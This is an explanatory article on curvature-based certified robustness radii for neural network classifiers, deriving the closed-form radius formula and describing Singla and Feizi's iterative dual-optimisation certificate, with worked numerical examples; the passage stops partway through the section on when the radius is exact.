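# Curvature-based certified radii for classifiers: closed-form formulas and iterative optimisation

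## What are a certified radius and a curvature bound?

A certified radius is a distance around an input within which no change can alter a classifier's decision. Researchers want such distances because of adversarial examples, which are inputs such as pictures or sound recordings altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a neural network's answer. Attack algorithms search for these alterations, but a failed search proves little because a better one may succeed. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the subject by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes a decade in which defences repeatedly withstood the known attacks and then failed against stronger or better-tuned ones. A certified radius comes from a proof about the network, so no later attack can succeed within that distance.

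Curvature-based certificates are one family of such proofs. They apply to networks whose output varies smoothly with the input, and they rely on a curvature bound, which limits how quickly the network's sensitivity can change as the input changes. Given this bound, one can compute a radius with either a formula that takes three numbers or an iterative optimisation that evaluates the network at many points.

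### The margin and the true distance

A neural network classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. For an input x0 and one rival class, the margin g(x) is the score at x of the class predicted at x0, minus the rival's score at x. The margin is positive where the predicted class outscores the rival and zero on the decision boundary, where the two scores tie. Some papers subtract the other way round, so a correct prediction has a negative margin. The letter γ denotes g(x0), the margin at the input.

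The true distance r* is the distance from x0 to the nearest point where another class ties with the predicted class. A ten-class problem has nine margins for each input, each with its own distance, and r* is the smallest of these distances. A certified radius is any proven lower bound on r*. Singla and Feizi (2020) define a robustness certificate the same way in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. Zero is always a valid lower bound but a useless one, so the difficulty is in proving a bound close to r*.

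Brau and colleagues point out that being hard to fool and being easy to certify are separate properties. A network may resist every attack anyone can devise and still give no way to prove that it is robust. A linear classifier can be certified exactly, because the distance to its boundary is the margin divided by the size of its slope, but if its margins are small then its certified radii are small too. A certificate also does not show that the prediction is right. If the network mistakes a 4 for a 9, the certificate guarantees that it makes the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certified radius reaches some stated size.

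### Why nobody computes the exact distance

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) writes r* as an optimisation problem, which is to find the largest ε such that no perturbation of size up to ε makes another class score higher than the predicted one. Checking a single ε requires finding the minimum of the margin over a ball of inputs. A network's margin has many local minima, so a descent algorithm that reaches one of them has not ruled out a lower one elsewhere.

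Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, are piecewise linear. A mixed-integer linear program can therefore encode the verification problem for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations, and a solver can in principle solve it. However, complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the computation needed grows rapidly with network size. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, note that smooth networks have no general complete formulation of this kind, although branch-and-bound methods, which split the input region and bound each part, can partly solve the problem.

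There may be no algorithm that can settle every exact verification question about networks with sigmoid, tanh and a few related units. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that such an algorithm exists if and only if another algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Whether the second algorithm exists is a question from Alfred Tarski that has been open since the 1950s. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that it does if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true. As of September 2026, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still gave the answer to Tarski's problem as a conjecture, and in November D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, still had to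 assume Schanuel's conjecture. The equivalence covers arbitrary properties of a network, so verifying only robustness around an input might be easier. Allowing a small error in the output also helps. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that bounding a network's outputs up to a fixed tolerance is NP-complete, and therefore decidable, for both smooth and piecewise-linear units.

Certificates get round all this by settling for less than r*.

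### Measuring perturbations and slopes

A certified radius depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation δ. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit on an image caps the change to each pixel separately. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. All three belong to the ℓp family, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with ℓ∞ as the limit as p → ∞.

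The gradient ∇g(x) lists how fast the margin changes along each input coordinate, and the right norm for measuring it depends on the norm used for the perturbations. Take a linear margin of two inputs with gradient (3, −4). A perturbation of ℓ2 length 1 can lower the margin by at most 5, the gradient's ℓ2 norm. If each coordinate may move by up to 1, the drop can reach 3 + 4 = 7, the gradient's ℓ1 norm. If the two coordinates' absolute changes may total at most 1, the largest drop is 4, the gradient's ℓ∞ norm, which comes from changing only the second coordinate. In each case, the right norm for the gradient is the dual of the perturbation norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. By Hölder's inequality, ∇g·δ never exceeds the dual norm of ∇g times the norm of δ. The letter b stands for the dual norm of the gradient at the input, ‖∇g(x0)‖.

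The Lipschitz constant L of the margin g is the most that g can change per unit of input distance, so |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of points x and y. If g is differentiable, L equals the largest gradient norm over the input space. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state this for the ℓ2 case in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

### The simplest certificate

These pieces already give a radius. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) has a derivation in two steps. By the mean value theorem, some point on the straight line from x0 to x0 + δ has a gradient that accounts for the entire change in the margin:

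g(x0 + δ) = γ + ∇g(x0 + sδ)·δ, for some s between 0 and 1.

Hölder's inequality then limits the damage, because the gradient norm at that point, wherever it is, cannot exceed L:

g(x0 + δ) ≥ γ − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below γ/L, so γ/L is a certified radius against this rival. The smallest such radius over all rivals is a certified radius for the prediction. If L holds only within distance R of the input, the certified radius is the smaller of γ/L and R. Once L is known, computing the radius takes a single run of the network.

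Brau and colleagues give the same result with an extra factor of 1/√2, so the radius in ℓ2 is γ/(√2·L). Their L bounds how fast the whole list of scores can change, and the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast. Anyone comparing radii across papers has to check which L each formula uses.

### What the Lipschitz radius leaves out

The formula γ/L does not include the gradient at x0, so at every input it allows for the margin falling at the network's steepest rate straight away, even where the margin is almost flat.

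A one-dimensional example shows how far the Lipschitz radius can fall short of the true distance to the boundary. Suppose the margin is g(x) = tanh(x), which crosses zero at x = 0, and the input is x0 = 2, so the true distance is 2. The margin at the input is γ ≈ 0.96, and the steepest slope of tanh is L = 1, at the origin, so the certified radius is γ/L ≈ 0.96, less than half the true distance. On a graph, this radius is the horizontal distance covered by a straight line that descends from (2, 0.96) to the axis at slope 1, whereas the curve itself has a slope of only about 0.07 at that point.

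To use the 0.07 one must know how soon the slope could worsen, and a curvature bound supplies exactly that. K is a curvature bound if the gradient changes by at most K per unit of input distance:

‖∇g(x) − ∇g(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for every pair of points, with the dual norm on the left.

For a twice-differentiable margin in ℓ2, the curvature bound K limits the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the margin with respect to the input. The Hessian's eigenvalues measure how sharply the margin bends in different directions, and K must be at least the absolute value of every eigenvalue at every point. Singla and Feizi use separate lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues, m and M. A single K corresponds to m = −K and M = K.

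The straight line on the graph now becomes a parabola, which starts at the point with the true slope and bends downwards with curvature K. It reaches the axis at the closed-form radius, r = (−b + √(b² + 2Kγ)) / K. For tanh, the second derivative is at most about 0.77 in absolute value, and using this as K gives a radius of 1.49, about 50% larger than the Lipschitz radius. A bound a hundred times larger is still valid, but it reduces the radius to 0.16, well below the Lipschitz radius.

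Both constants improve when one of the two points being compared is fixed at the input and only the other varies. Entesari and colleagues call these anchored constants. In their example, tanh at x = 2, the anchored Lipschitz constant is below 0.582, while the global one is 1. This raises the Lipschitz radius to 1.66, above the curvature radius of 1.49 obtained with the global K. Anchoring the curvature as well lowers K to about 0.50 and raises the curvature radius to 1.83. A fair comparison of the two kinds of certificate must therefore anchor both or neither.

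### Why the network has to be smooth

The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Two inputs on either side of that kink can be arbitrarily close together while their gradients differ by a fixed amount, so no finite K exists. Sampling the Hessian would miss this, because a ReLU network is exactly linear away from its kinks. Every sampled Hessian would be zero, which would suggest that K = 0 and lead someone to certify the network as if it were linear everywhere. Singla and Feizi therefore say that their technique does not apply to ReLU networks. For the two-layer case, they instead give a quadratic function that provably stays below the margin. The Lipschitz radius still applies to ReLU networks, because their slope has a maximum despite the kinks.

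Smooth units avoid the jump. Tanh bends by at most 0.77, as above. The sigmoid, an S-curve from 0 to 1, bends by at most about 0.1, and softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, by at most 0.25. The exponential linear unit (ELU) is a borderline case: it equals z for positive z and, in its standard form, eᶻ − 1 for negative z. The two halves meet with the same slope but different bends, so the second derivative does not exist at zero. The slope still changes at a limited rate. A curvature bound defined through the gradient, as Entesari and colleagues define it, covers ELU networks, while an argument that needs the Hessian everywhere does not. (With a scaling factor other than 1 on the negative half, the slopes no longer meet and ELU has a kink like ReLU's.)

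### Proven bounds and sampled estimates

L and K are both maxima over infinitely many points, so computing the gradient or Hessian at many sample points and taking the largest value can underestimate them but not overestimate them. Since a smaller constant gives a larger radius, any underestimate makes the radius too large.

CLEVER, a robustness score from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), refines the shortcut. It samples gradients in a ball around the input, uses extreme value theory to estimate the maximum from the largest samples, and substitutes that estimate for L. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and showed that the score fails on networks with masked gradients, where the slope is uninformative at most points even though the decision can flip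 nearby. The objection also applies to curvature. Singla and Feizi plot the largest Hessian eigenvalues found on test images next to their proven bound, but only the proven bound can be used in a certificate.

Mistakes of this kind can also arise from how the bounds are computed. In ℓ2, proven values of L and K usually depend on the norms of the network's weight matrices. The standard way to compute such a norm is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how much it grows. Brau and colleagues warn that power iteration approaches the norm from below, so stopping early inflates the radius. An alternative called Gram iteration approaches the norm from above and is safe to stop at any time. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) documents an underestimate in an earlier published certifier. On a small network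 whose first-layer constant was exactly 10⁻⁵, a flaw in the rescaling step gave about 9.43 × 10⁻⁶. The resulting constant for the margin was 1.89 × 10⁻⁵, but safety required at least 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the radius was about 6% too large.

Another gap is that proofs of certificates generally assume exact real arithmetic, while deployed networks use floating point, which rounds. Strictly speaking, a network with rounding is not a Lipschitz function. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this for Lipschitz certificates by keeping the Lipschitz constant from exact arithmetic and separately bounding how far the rounded outputs can differ from the exact ones.

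### What "closed form" and "order" mean

A closed-form radius needs no search once K is known. We run the network and compute the gradient at the input, then put γ, b and K into the formula. Computing K may still require power iteration on every weight matrix, but a global K is the same for every input, so it only needs to be computed once. The iterative alternative, Singla and Feizi's Curvature-based Robustness Certificate (CRC), starts from the same kind of curvature bound and then runs an optimisation for each input.

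Papers define the order of these certificates differently. Singla and Feizi go by the derivative that the proof bounds, so they call a certificate based on a Hessian bound second-order. Entesari and colleagues go by the derivative evaluated at the input, here the gradient, so they call a certificate from the same curvature bound first-order. Entesari and Fazlyab use the same convention as Entesari and colleagues and add a higher-order certificate, which evaluates the Hessian at the input and bounds how fast the Hessian can change.

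| What the bound uses | Name in Singla and Feizi | Name in Entesari and Fazlyab |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at the input, limit on the slope | first-order | zeroth-order |
| Margin and gradient at the input, limit on the curvature | second-order | first-order |
| Margin, gradient and Hessian at the input, limit on how fast the Hessian changes | (none) | second-order |

A "second-order certificate" from 2020 and one from 2026 are thus different bounds, and the names "Lipschitz radius" and "curvature radius" avoid the confusion.

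## How is the closed-form radius derived?

The derivation first bounds the margin from below by a quadratic function of the distance from the input, then finds the distance at which the quadratic reaches zero. The steps below follow the proof by Entesari and colleagues, with the signs changed so that the margin is positive as long as the prediction stays the same.

### From the gradient to a quadratic bound

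Take any perturbation δ and move in a straight line from x0 to x0 + δ. After a fraction t of the way, the point is x0 + tδ and the margin is changing at the rate ∇g(x0 + tδ)·δ. Adding up these changes along the line gives the margin at the far end:

g(x0 + δ) = γ + ∫₀¹ ∇g(x0 + tδ)·δ dt.

The only gradient we know is the one at the input. So we write each gradient along the line as that one plus a difference:

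g(x0 + δ) = γ + ∇g(x0)·δ + ∫₀¹ [∇g(x0 + tδ) − ∇g(x0)]·δ dt.

This expression is still exact. The first two terms are the linear approximation of the margin, and the integral, called the remainder, is the error of that approximation.

Hölder's inequality now limits both parts. The linear term can lower the margin by at most b‖δ‖. Inside the integral, the loss at each t is at most the dual norm of the gradient difference times ‖δ‖. The two gradients belong to points a distance t‖δ‖ apart, so the curvature bound caps their difference at Kt‖δ‖, and the loss at each t is at most Kt‖δ‖². The integral of t from 0 to 1 is ½, which gives

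g(x0 + δ) ≥ γ − b‖δ‖ − (K/2)‖δ‖².

The factor of ½ arises because the gradient difference starts at zero and grows along the path, so its average is half its final value.

This proof only ever compares x0 with another point, so an anchored K is enough. It also takes no second derivatives, so it covers ELU networks. *On Extensions of CLEVER* derives the same inequality by expanding the margin using the Hessian at some unknown point between x0 and x0 + δ, which requires a twice-differentiable network.

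### Solving the quadratic

Write r for the length of δ. The lower bound γ − br − (K/2)r² equals γ at r = 0 and falls steadily as r grows, so it crosses zero exactly once. Setting it to zero and rearranging gives

(K/2)r² + br − γ = 0,

and the quadratic formula gives two roots, (−b ± √(b² + 2Kγ)) / K. The root with the minus sign is negative and cannot be a distance. The other is the closed-form radius:

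r = (−b + √(b² + 2Kγ)) / K.

At any shorter distance the lower bound is positive, and so is the margin. At exactly r, the two classes might tie.

If γ = 1, b = 1 and K = 4, the square root is √(1 + 8) = 3, so r = (−1 + 3)/4 = 0.5. At this radius, the slope and the curvature each account for 0.5 of the margin. If the margin were exactly linear, the radius would be 1.

Computing certified accuracy at one fixed radius ε only requires checking whether γ exceeds bε + (K/2)ε², with no square root. Entesari and Fazlyab write the bound in this form, as a worst case over a ball of fixed size. In the example, a radius of 0.4 passes because 0.4 + 0.32 is below 1, and a radius of 0.6 fails.

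### Why no search is needed

The input of an image classifier has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and the certificate has to hold for every perturbation of them. The worst case of a sum is usually hard to find without optimising over all these perturbations, because different perturbations are worst for different terms. Adding up the separate worst cases would overestimate the damage.

Here the same perturbation is worst for both terms. The quadratic term depends only on the length of δ, so every perturbation of length ε makes it equally bad. That leaves us free to choose the direction that is worst for the linear term:

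- In ℓ2, move a distance ε directly against the gradient.
- In ℓ∞, move every coordinate by ε, each against the sign of its own partial derivative.
- In ℓ1, spend all of ε on the coordinate where the gradient is largest in absolute value.

Each of these perturbations has the full length ε, so the minimum of the quadratic bound over the ball is exactly γ − bε − (K/2)ε². Finding the radius therefore requires solving only a quadratic equation in ε, even when the input has thousands of dimensions.

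The norm used for K has to match the norm of the perturbation. For ℓ∞ perturbations, K must bound the change in the gradient, measured in the ℓ1 norm, per unit of ℓ∞ distance. Most methods for bounding K work in ℓ2, so Entesari and Fazlyab give a conversion. If each of n coordinates may change by up to ε, the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation is at most nε². The conversion therefore multiplies the ℓ2 constant by n and uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient for b. The same formula applies because both terms are still at their worst when every coordinate changes by the full ε, but the curvature constant grows by a factor of 784 for a 28 × 28 pixel image.

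The closed form can be pessimistic because it lets the margin bend downwards at the full rate K in every direction, including the one in which it already falls fastest. In a real network, the margin may bend most strongly in a different direction. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how well the two directions agree for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It used the training loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is, in place of the margin. On a scale where 1 means that the directions coincide, the average over 1,000 test images was 0.43, and it rose to 0.90 after further training on adversarial examples. Two random directions would score about 0.02. The closed form's assumption is therefore less pessimistic than it looks, at least for networks trained this way, though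 the measurements cover the curvature at the images themselves and not the worst curvature nearby.

No formula that uses only γ, b and K can certify a larger radius, because a margin with these values can reach zero at distance r. One such margin varies along a single direction and equals γ − bs − (K/2)s² at a distance s from the input in that direction. Its value at the input is γ, its gradient there has norm b, and its gradient changes at the rate K everywhere. A method that certifies a larger radius must therefore use more information about the network, such as its Hessian at the input or its gradients at other points.

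### Taking the minimum over rival classes

The derivation so far covers one rival class. As with the Lipschitz radius, the certified radius for the prediction is the smallest radius over all rival classes, each of which has its own γ, b and K.

The rival with the second-highest score, the runner-up, may not set this minimum. Suppose the runner-up has the numbers above, γ = 1, b = 1 and K = 4, which give a radius of 0.5. Another rival has a slightly larger margin, γ = 1.125, and the same K, but its margin falls more steeply, with b = 4. Its radius is (−4 + √(16 + 9))/4 = 0.25. Unless they state otherwise, Singla and Feizi test only against the runner-up, so the radii they report hold against that rival but not necessarily against the rest.

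The formula has to be applied to each rival separately, and the smallest of the resulting radii taken at the end, because each rival's margin is smooth on its own. A single margin defined as the smallest of all the rivals' margins would have a kink wherever two rivals swap places as the closest competitor, so, like a ReLU network, it would have no finite K.

### Small curvature and flat gradients

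Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by b + √(b² + 2Kγ) gives an equivalent form:

r = 2γ / (b + √(b² + 2Kγ)).

K is no longer the only term in the denominator, so K = 0 doesn't cause division by zero. When K = 0, the radius is 2γ/(2b) = γ/b, the exact distance to the boundary of a linear classifier. In *An alternative quadratic formula*, Hungerbühler (2017) derives the general version by dividing the quadratic equation by x² and solving for 1/x. He points out that the formula stays correct when the squared term disappears.

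At the other extreme, if the gradient at the input is zero, then b = 0 and r = √(2γ/K). The radius can never exceed either limit. In the tanh example from the previous section, where γ ≈ 0.96, b ≈ 0.07 and K ≈ 0.77, the linear limit γ/b is about 13.6, far beyond the true distance of 2. The flat-gradient limit is 1.58, close to the closed-form radius of 1.49, because the margin is so flat at that input that curvature almost entirely determines the radius.

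The size of 2Kγ relative to b² determines which limit matters. The radius is the linear limit γ/b multiplied by 2/(1 + √(1 + 2Kγ/b²)). In the worked example, 2Kγ/b² is 8, so the multiplier is ½ and the radius is half the linear limit. Because of the square root, a curvature bound K that is a hundred times too large shrinks the radius by at most a factor of ten. Raising K from 4 to 400 in the example lowers the radius from 0.5 to about 0.068.

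The second form is also more accurate on a computer when 2Kγ is tiny compared with b², because the original form then subtracts two nearly equal numbers and most of their correct digits cancel. *Revisiting "What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-point Arithmetic"* (Lafage, 2020) illustrates this catastrophic cancellation with three-digit decimals. The difference 3.34² − 3.33² is 0.0667, but rounding each square to three digits before subtracting gives 0.1, which is 50% too large.

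The same problem can make a certificate invalid. Let γ = b = 1 and K = 10⁻⁷, so the radius is almost exactly 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, b² + 2Kγ rounds to about 1.00000024 and its square root to about 1.00000012. Subtracting 1 and dividing by K gives 1.19, so the computer would certify a radius 19% larger than the formula gives. With K = 10⁻⁸, the sum rounds to exactly 1 and the computed radius is zero, which is valid but useless. The second form gives 1 in both cases, to within ordinary rounding error, so a strict certifier would still have to round the result down.

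The derivation does not account for rounding inside the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* shows how this rounding can invalidate Lipschitz certificates. On normally trained models, counterexamples to the certificates appeared only at radii of about two millionths or less. On a handwritten-digit classifier with deliberately altered weights, a certifier approved 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3, and a search found counterexamples for 24 of them. The paper's remedy applies only to activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, which excludes sigmoid and tanh, two of the smooth functions for which people use curvature certificates.

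### Where the formula came from

*On Extensions of CLEVER* gave the formula in October 2018. In its theorem, K is the largest Hessian norm inside a ball of radius R around the input, and the certified radius is the smaller of R and the closed-form radius. The theorem therefore does not need a Hessian bound over the whole input space, but the certificate cannot extend beyond the ball.

The theorem was a valid guarantee for ℓ2, but the reported numbers were not certificates because the researchers had no proven value for K. They estimated K by sampling, just as the original CLEVER score estimates the Lipschitz constant, and ran power iteration on the Hessian at each sampled point. They compared their curvature scores with CLEVER's Lipschitz scores on a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10 with 72.6% validation accuracy. For each image they used three rival classes: the runner-up, a random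 class and the class with the lowest predicted probability. The table gives their ℓ2 results and the average distance at which a strong adversarial attack, Carlini–Wagner, succeeded.

| Rival class | Images with a larger curvature score | Average Lipschitz score | Average curvature score | Average attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 82% | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.101 |
| Random | 24% | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.264 |
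| Least likely | 46% | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.310 |

Part of this pattern fits the formula. The curvature term grows with the square of the distance, so it should lower the score least against the runner-up, whose boundary is usually the nearest. But the least likely class is further away than the random one on average, and the curvature score does better against it, so distance cannot fully explain the pattern. All the average scores lie below the attack distances, as valid lower bounds would, but this is a weak check because an attack may miss the nearest adversarial example. A score could then exceed the true distance to that example and still lie below the attack distance.

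The theorem also has an error that would matter outside ℓ2. Its statement uses the perturbation's norm for the gradient, while its proof correctly uses the dual norm. The two are identical in ℓ2, the only norm used in the experiments. For ℓ∞ perturbations, however, the norm in the statement can give an invalid radius. For example, suppose a linear margin has gradient (3, −4) and γ = 7. Changing both coordinates by 1 can reduce the margin to zero, so the true distance is 1. The ℓ∞ norm of the gradient is 4, and using it for b gives a radius of 7/4 = 1.75. For ℓ1 perturbations, the error makes the radius smaller than necessary but still valid.

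A month later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published a similar expression for the training loss. Let c be how much the loss can rise before the classification changes, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian at the input. Their lower bound on the distance is the closed-form radius with c in place of γ, ν in place of K and the gradient norm of the loss in place of b. Their upper bound has the same form but uses only the part of the gradient along the direction of strongest curvature. The two bounds coincide when the gradient points in exactly that direction, so they measured how closely the gradient aligns with it.

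These bounds hold only if the loss is exactly quadratic near the input. The eigenvalue ν describes the curvature at one point only, so the lower bound is not a certificate for the network itself. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a simplified lower bound, c/‖∇ℓ‖ − 2νc²/‖∇ℓ‖³, where ℓ is the loss. It is useful only when the curvature is small. In the worked example, it gives −7, while the full expression gives 0.5.

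They aimed to explain why low curvature is associated with robustness and to train networks to have low curvature. On CIFAR-10, penalising curvature during training raised one network's accuracy under a strong attack from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for training on adversarial examples.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, stated a more general condition. A radius ε is safe if the margin is at least bε + ω(ε), where ω(ε) is any upper bound on the error of the linear approximation within distance ε. Choosing ω(ε) = (K/2)ε² gives the same quadratic inequality. They used the correct dual norm, and their argument does not require a second derivative. But they too estimated the bound by sampling, and they described the result as a heuristic measure of robustness.

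*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) removed the need to choose the ball in advance. Let K_R be the largest Hessian norm inside a ball of radius R. The distance to the boundary is then at least the smaller of R and γ/(b + (R/2)K_R), and R can be chosen to maximise this lower bound. If the same K holds everywhere, γ/(b + RK/2) falls as R rises, so the bound is largest where R = γ/(b + RK/2). Rearranging gives (K/2)R² + bR − γ = 0, the equation solved above. If the curvature is lower near the input, K_R is smaller for small balls, and the bound can exceed the closed-form radius based on a global K.

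Mustafa and colleagues used their bound to justify a training penalty and did not compute certificates from it either. To make the penalty practical to compute, they replaced the maximum over the ball with the Hessian norm at the training example.

By 2020, the formula existed in several versions, but there was no proven curvature bound K for a deep network. Singla and Feizi supplied one that year, though they paired it with their iterative optimisation. They described their work as the first to show the value of second-order information for provable robustness. *On Extensions of CLEVER* contained the earlier theorem, but without a proven K it could not certify any deep network in practice.

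In 2024, Entesari and colleagues combined the closed-form radius with their own method for proving a bound on K layer by layer. Their Proposition 2.1 gives the radius for any ℓp norm, with the correct dual norm, anchored constants and the minimum over rival classes. They presented the closed form as an advance on Singla and Feizi's numerical optimisation and did not cite *On Extensions of CLEVER*. The square-root formula was not new in 2024, but using it with a provable K for deep networks was an advance on the sampled scores of 2018.

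With a formula, one can also train for large radii directly by differentiating r with respect to the network's weights. Entesari and colleagues propose a training loss that rewards larger certified radii, but say that computing the radius for every training example may take too much computation for large problems. In their experiments, they penalised the global curvature bound instead.

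## How does the iterative method compute a radius?

The closed-form radius is the largest radius provable from γ, b and K alone. CRC, the iterative certificate of Singla and Feizi, also uses the margin's gradient at a sequence of other points. It works in ℓ2 and considers one rival class at a time, so r* means the distance to the nearest point where the predicted class ties with a single rival, until the discussion of several rivals below.

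### A lower bound from every multiplier

Finding r* is a constrained problem: minimise ½‖x − x0‖² subject to g(x) = 0. Squaring and halving the distance leaves the nearest point where it was and makes the derivatives simpler. The constraint is the hard part, because a network's decision boundary can have almost any shape. Lagrange's method drops the constraint and adds a multiple η of the margin to the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

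½‖x − x0‖² + η g(x).

For a fixed multiplier η, let d(η) be the minimum of the Lagrangian over all inputs x, whether or not they lie on the boundary. At the nearest boundary point the margin is zero, so the Lagrangian there equals ½r*² whatever η is. A minimum over all points can't exceed the value at one of them, so

d(η) ≤ ½r*².

Whenever d(η) is positive, √(2d(η)) is therefore a certified radius. This argument, known as weak duality, requires no assumption about curvature. The dual certificate is the largest such radius over the permitted multipliers.

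If the margin is again tanh(x) but the input is x0 = 1, the true distance to the boundary is 1. With η = 0.5, the Lagrangian is smallest at x ≈ 0.67, where it equals about 0.347, and the certified radius is √0.694 ≈ 0.83. With η = 1, the minimum is at x = 0, on the boundary, and the radius is 1. With η = 1.2, the minimum lies beyond the boundary and the radius falls to 0.98. All three radii are valid, but only η = 1 gives the true distance.

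For an input x0 with a positive margin γ, a negative multiplier η certifies nothing. The Lagrangian at x0 equals ηγ, which is negative, so d(η) is negative too.

### Which multipliers are safe

d(η) is the global minimum of the Lagrangian, which contains the non-convex margin. A descent algorithm may therefore stop at a local minimum, where the value may be larger than d(η) and the resulting radius too large. For example, with the tanh margin, x0 = 2 and η = 2.2, descent from x0 stops at a local minimum near x = 1.75. The value there would give a radius of 2.05, but the boundary is only 2 away. The global minimum is on the other side of the boundary, near x = −0.15, and gives a valid radius of 1.99.

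The curvature bound prevents this by limiting η. The Hessian of ½‖x − x0‖² is the identity matrix, which has the eigenvalue 1 in every direction. Adding η g(x) changes the Hessian to I + η∇²g(x), whose eigenvalues are 1 + ηλ for each eigenvalue λ of the margin's Hessian. Every λ lies between m, which is negative, and M, which is positive. That leaves two cases:

- If η is positive or zero, no eigenvalue of the Lagrangian's Hessian is below 1 + ηm, which is at least zero when η ≤ −1/m.
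- If η is negative, none is below 1 + ηM, which is at least zero when η ≥ −1/M.

The Lagrangian is therefore convex in x for −1/M ≤ η ≤ −1/m, which is the first half of Singla and Feizi's Theorem 1. Because it is convex, any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum.

Since only positive multipliers are useful here, the relevant limit is η ≤ −1/m. It depends on how sharply the margin can bend downwards, not upwards. Singla and Feizi compute separate values of m and M only for two-layer networks. For deeper networks they use a single K, so the limit is η ≤ 1/K. In the tanh example 1/K is about 1.30, which rules out η = 2.2.

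With a single K, the proof does not need second derivatives. If the margin's gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, then multiplying the margin by η ≤ 1/K gives a function whose gradient changes by at most 1 per unit, which the curvature of the distance term offsets. ELU networks therefore qualify, as they do for the closed form. An anchored K does not suffice, because convexity involves pairs of points anywhere in the input space, while the closed-form proof only compares points with x0.

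Singla and Feizi also allow curvature bounds that hold only in a convex region around the input, as long as the optimisation never leaves that region. Such a bound covers only the points of the decision boundary inside the region, so the certified radius cannot extend past the region's edge.

The restriction to ℓ2 comes from the distance term. Half the squared Euclidean distance curves upwards equally in all directions, so it can offset downward curvature of the margin in any of them. Half the squared ℓ∞ distance does not change when a coordinate other than the largest moves slightly, so it cannot offset the margin's curvature in those directions.

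### The two loops of the algorithm

CRC has an outer loop that searches for the best η and an inner loop that minimises the Lagrangian for the current η.

The outer loop can use bisection because d(η) is concave. For each fixed x, the Lagrangian is a straight line in η, and the minimum of a set of straight lines is concave. The slope of d(η) is the margin at the point x that solves the inner problem, so increasing η raises the bound if that margin is positive, and η is already too large if it is negative. Each step tests the middle of the remaining interval and discards one half, so 30 steps shrink the interval to about a billionth of its original length.

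The inner loop starts at some point x_k and has to find one with a lower value of the Lagrangian. For positive η, it uses the update

x_{k+1} = (x0 + ηM x_k − η∇g(x_k)) / (1 + ηM).

Rearranging the update shows that it is an ordinary gradient step:

x_{k+1} = x_k − [x_k − x0 + η∇g(x_k)] / (1 + ηM).

The expression in square brackets is the gradient of the Lagrangian at x_k, and 1/(1 + ηM) is the step size. This step size prevents the update from going so far past the minimum that it lands higher than it started, because 1 + ηM is the largest curvature the Lagrangian can have.

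The proof uses majorisation-minimisation, which replaces a difficult function with a simpler one that is never below it. The upper curvature bound gives

g(x) ≤ g(x_k) + ∇g(x_k)·(x − x_k) + (M/2)‖x − x_k‖².

Putting the right-hand side in place of g(x) turns the Lagrangian into a quadratic function that touches the original at x_k and is nowhere below it. Setting the derivative of this quadratic to zero gives the update formula. At the new point the quadratic is no higher than it was at x_k, and the Lagrangian is no higher than the quadratic, so the update cannot increase the Lagrangian. (For negative η, the same argument works with m in place of M.)

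In the example with x0 = 1 and η = 0.5, the step size is about 0.72. The first two updates move x from the input to 0.85 and then to 0.77, toward the minimum at 0.67.

For a correctly classified input, an unnecessarily large M shortens the steps and slows the inner loop. An unnecessarily large −m narrows the range of multipliers, which can lower the certified radius even if the optimisation is perfect.

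The appendix to Singla and Feizi's paper sets a maximum of 30 bisection steps, with up to 20 updates in each, and a stopping tolerance of 10⁻⁵. That is up to 600 gradient evaluations per rival class, whereas the closed-form radius in Proposition 2.1 of Entesari and colleagues needs one. Stopping the inner loop early also leaves a small error in the unsafe direction, because the Lagrangian is higher at an unfinished solution than at its minimum.

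### When the radius is exact

Unlike the closed form, CRC has a test that can show its radius is the true distance to the boundary. By the second half of Theorem 1, the algorithm's solution x(cert) is a nearest boundary point if g(x(cert)) = 0.

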